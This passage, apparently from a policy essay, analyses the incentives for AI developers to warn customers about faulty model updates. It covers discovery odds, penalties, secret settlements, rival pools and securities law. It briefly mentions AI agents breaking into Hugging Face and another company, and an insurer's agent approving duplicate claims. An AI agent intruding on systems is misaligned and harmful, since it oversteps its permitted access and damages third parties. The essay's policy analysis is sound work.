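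Every row of the developer's table depends on the chance that somebody else will find the fault. Raising that chance from 5% to 20% quadruples the expected cost of silence without any new penalty. Yet developers' terms of service often forbid the research that would raise it. Bommasani and colleagues report that researchers who look for safety flaws risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. The California report recommends a safe harbour for such research, similar to the one for people who test computer security in good faith.

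GovAI would also require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in, and in such a case a careless developer might never be found.

Outside researchers are unlikely to discover that an insurer's agent has begun to approve duplicate claims, because they have neither the claims nor the prompt. Other customers are more likely to discover the problem. A public page where customers could report sudden changes in a model, with dates, would let firms with the same odd result find each other. The page would cost the developer almost nothing to host, but the developer may be reluctant to host it because it would let customers compare problems.

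### How incentives can misfire

Limiting claims against firms that warn of faults could make those firms less careful. Suppose one update in five would be faulty without a new test, which costs the developer 30 per release and prevents any fault in the update. Without the limit, the developer stays silent about a faulty update and loses 200, so the test saves 40 on average and is worth running. If claims after a warning fall to 50, the developer warns, and a faulty update costs it only 100 in total. The test now saves 20 on average, so the developer drops it, and customers hear about more faults because more updates are faulty.

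Kaplow and Shavell's result suggests how to avoid this. If claims after a warning fall only to 140, a warning costs the developer 190, which is still less than silence. The test then saves 38, so the developer keeps running it. In practice nobody knows the chance of discovery well enough to set the discount this precisely, so a penalty for silence is safer where discovery is fairly likely. With the 500 penalty and no relief, a faulty update costs 250 and the test saves 50. Where discovery is unlikely, some relief is probably unavoidable, and a buyer can require the test in the contract so that the developer can't drop it.

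Penalties for silence also lead firms to warn about everything, as Crossrail's contractors did under NEC3, the edition before NEC4. A firm could also send a vague notice after every odd event and claim relief later if one of them turns out badly. Relief should therefore depend on a notice with the facts that the model clause requires and on a repair within an agreed time. The Environmental Protection Agency similarly requires a company to correct what it discloses.

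The two firms might also agree to keep a problem secret, with the developer paying the insurer's whole $60,000 loss in return for confidentiality. That removes the customer most likely to expose the fault. If the chance of discovery then falls from 20% to 5%, silence costs the developer $60,000 plus an expected $50,000, or $110,000 in total, compared with $250,000 for warning everyone. Both firms are satisfied, and the other customers keep paying duplicates. If claims are cut to $50,000, a warning costs $100,000, only slightly less than the secret deal. A contract should say that no settlement can restrict what either firm tells other customers, people who have been harmed or the authorities. Giving relief only to the firm that reports first would make such deals less stable, as it did with cartels. So would the Danish rule that each party to an event must file its own report.

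Pools of rival developers raise a different worry, because members could use meetings about safety flaws to discuss prices and release dates. Separating safety information from commercial information, as Kolt and colleagues do, would help. So would having a neutral body collect the reports, because competitors would then not need to meet.

Rivals can also exploit a warning directly. If a developer warns 400 customers, a competitor's sales staff get hold of the notice, and 2% of those customers leave, the developer loses $240,000 a year at $30,000 each, which almost doubles the cost of the warning. Customers who leave after discovering a concealed fault are presumably angrier, and the $1 million estimate already allows for them, but a sales director will notice the ones who leave this quarter because of a warning. A developer can send the notice only to customers with the affected use and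 ask them not to publish it during the repair. A public buyer can help by asking every bidder for its record of warnings and questioning any bidder that has none.

The calculation changes most for a company about to go public. If investors value a developer at $10 billion and news of a warning lowers the price by 1%, the loss is $100 million, or 400 times the $250,000 that the warning would otherwise cost. No discount on claims makes up for that, and the executives who decide whether to send the warning often own shares. An ordinary fault in one update would not lower the price that much, but an agent's break-in at another company could.

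Securities law, by contrast, encourages disclosure. In the United States, a company that leaves a material fact out of its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares, can be liable to investors who bought them even if it did not mean to deceive anyone. An undisclosed failure that comes out after the sale can therefore cost far more than it would have cost a private company. Which effect is stronger depends again on how likely the company thinks discovery is, and executives close to a sale may underestimate that likelihood.

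A developer can reduce the effect of warnings on its sale price by sending notices routinely, starting years before the sale. Investors who have seen a batch of near misses every month since the company was small have already allowed for them in the price, so they learn little from the next batch. A developer that issues its first warning in the month before the sale will find it very expensive.
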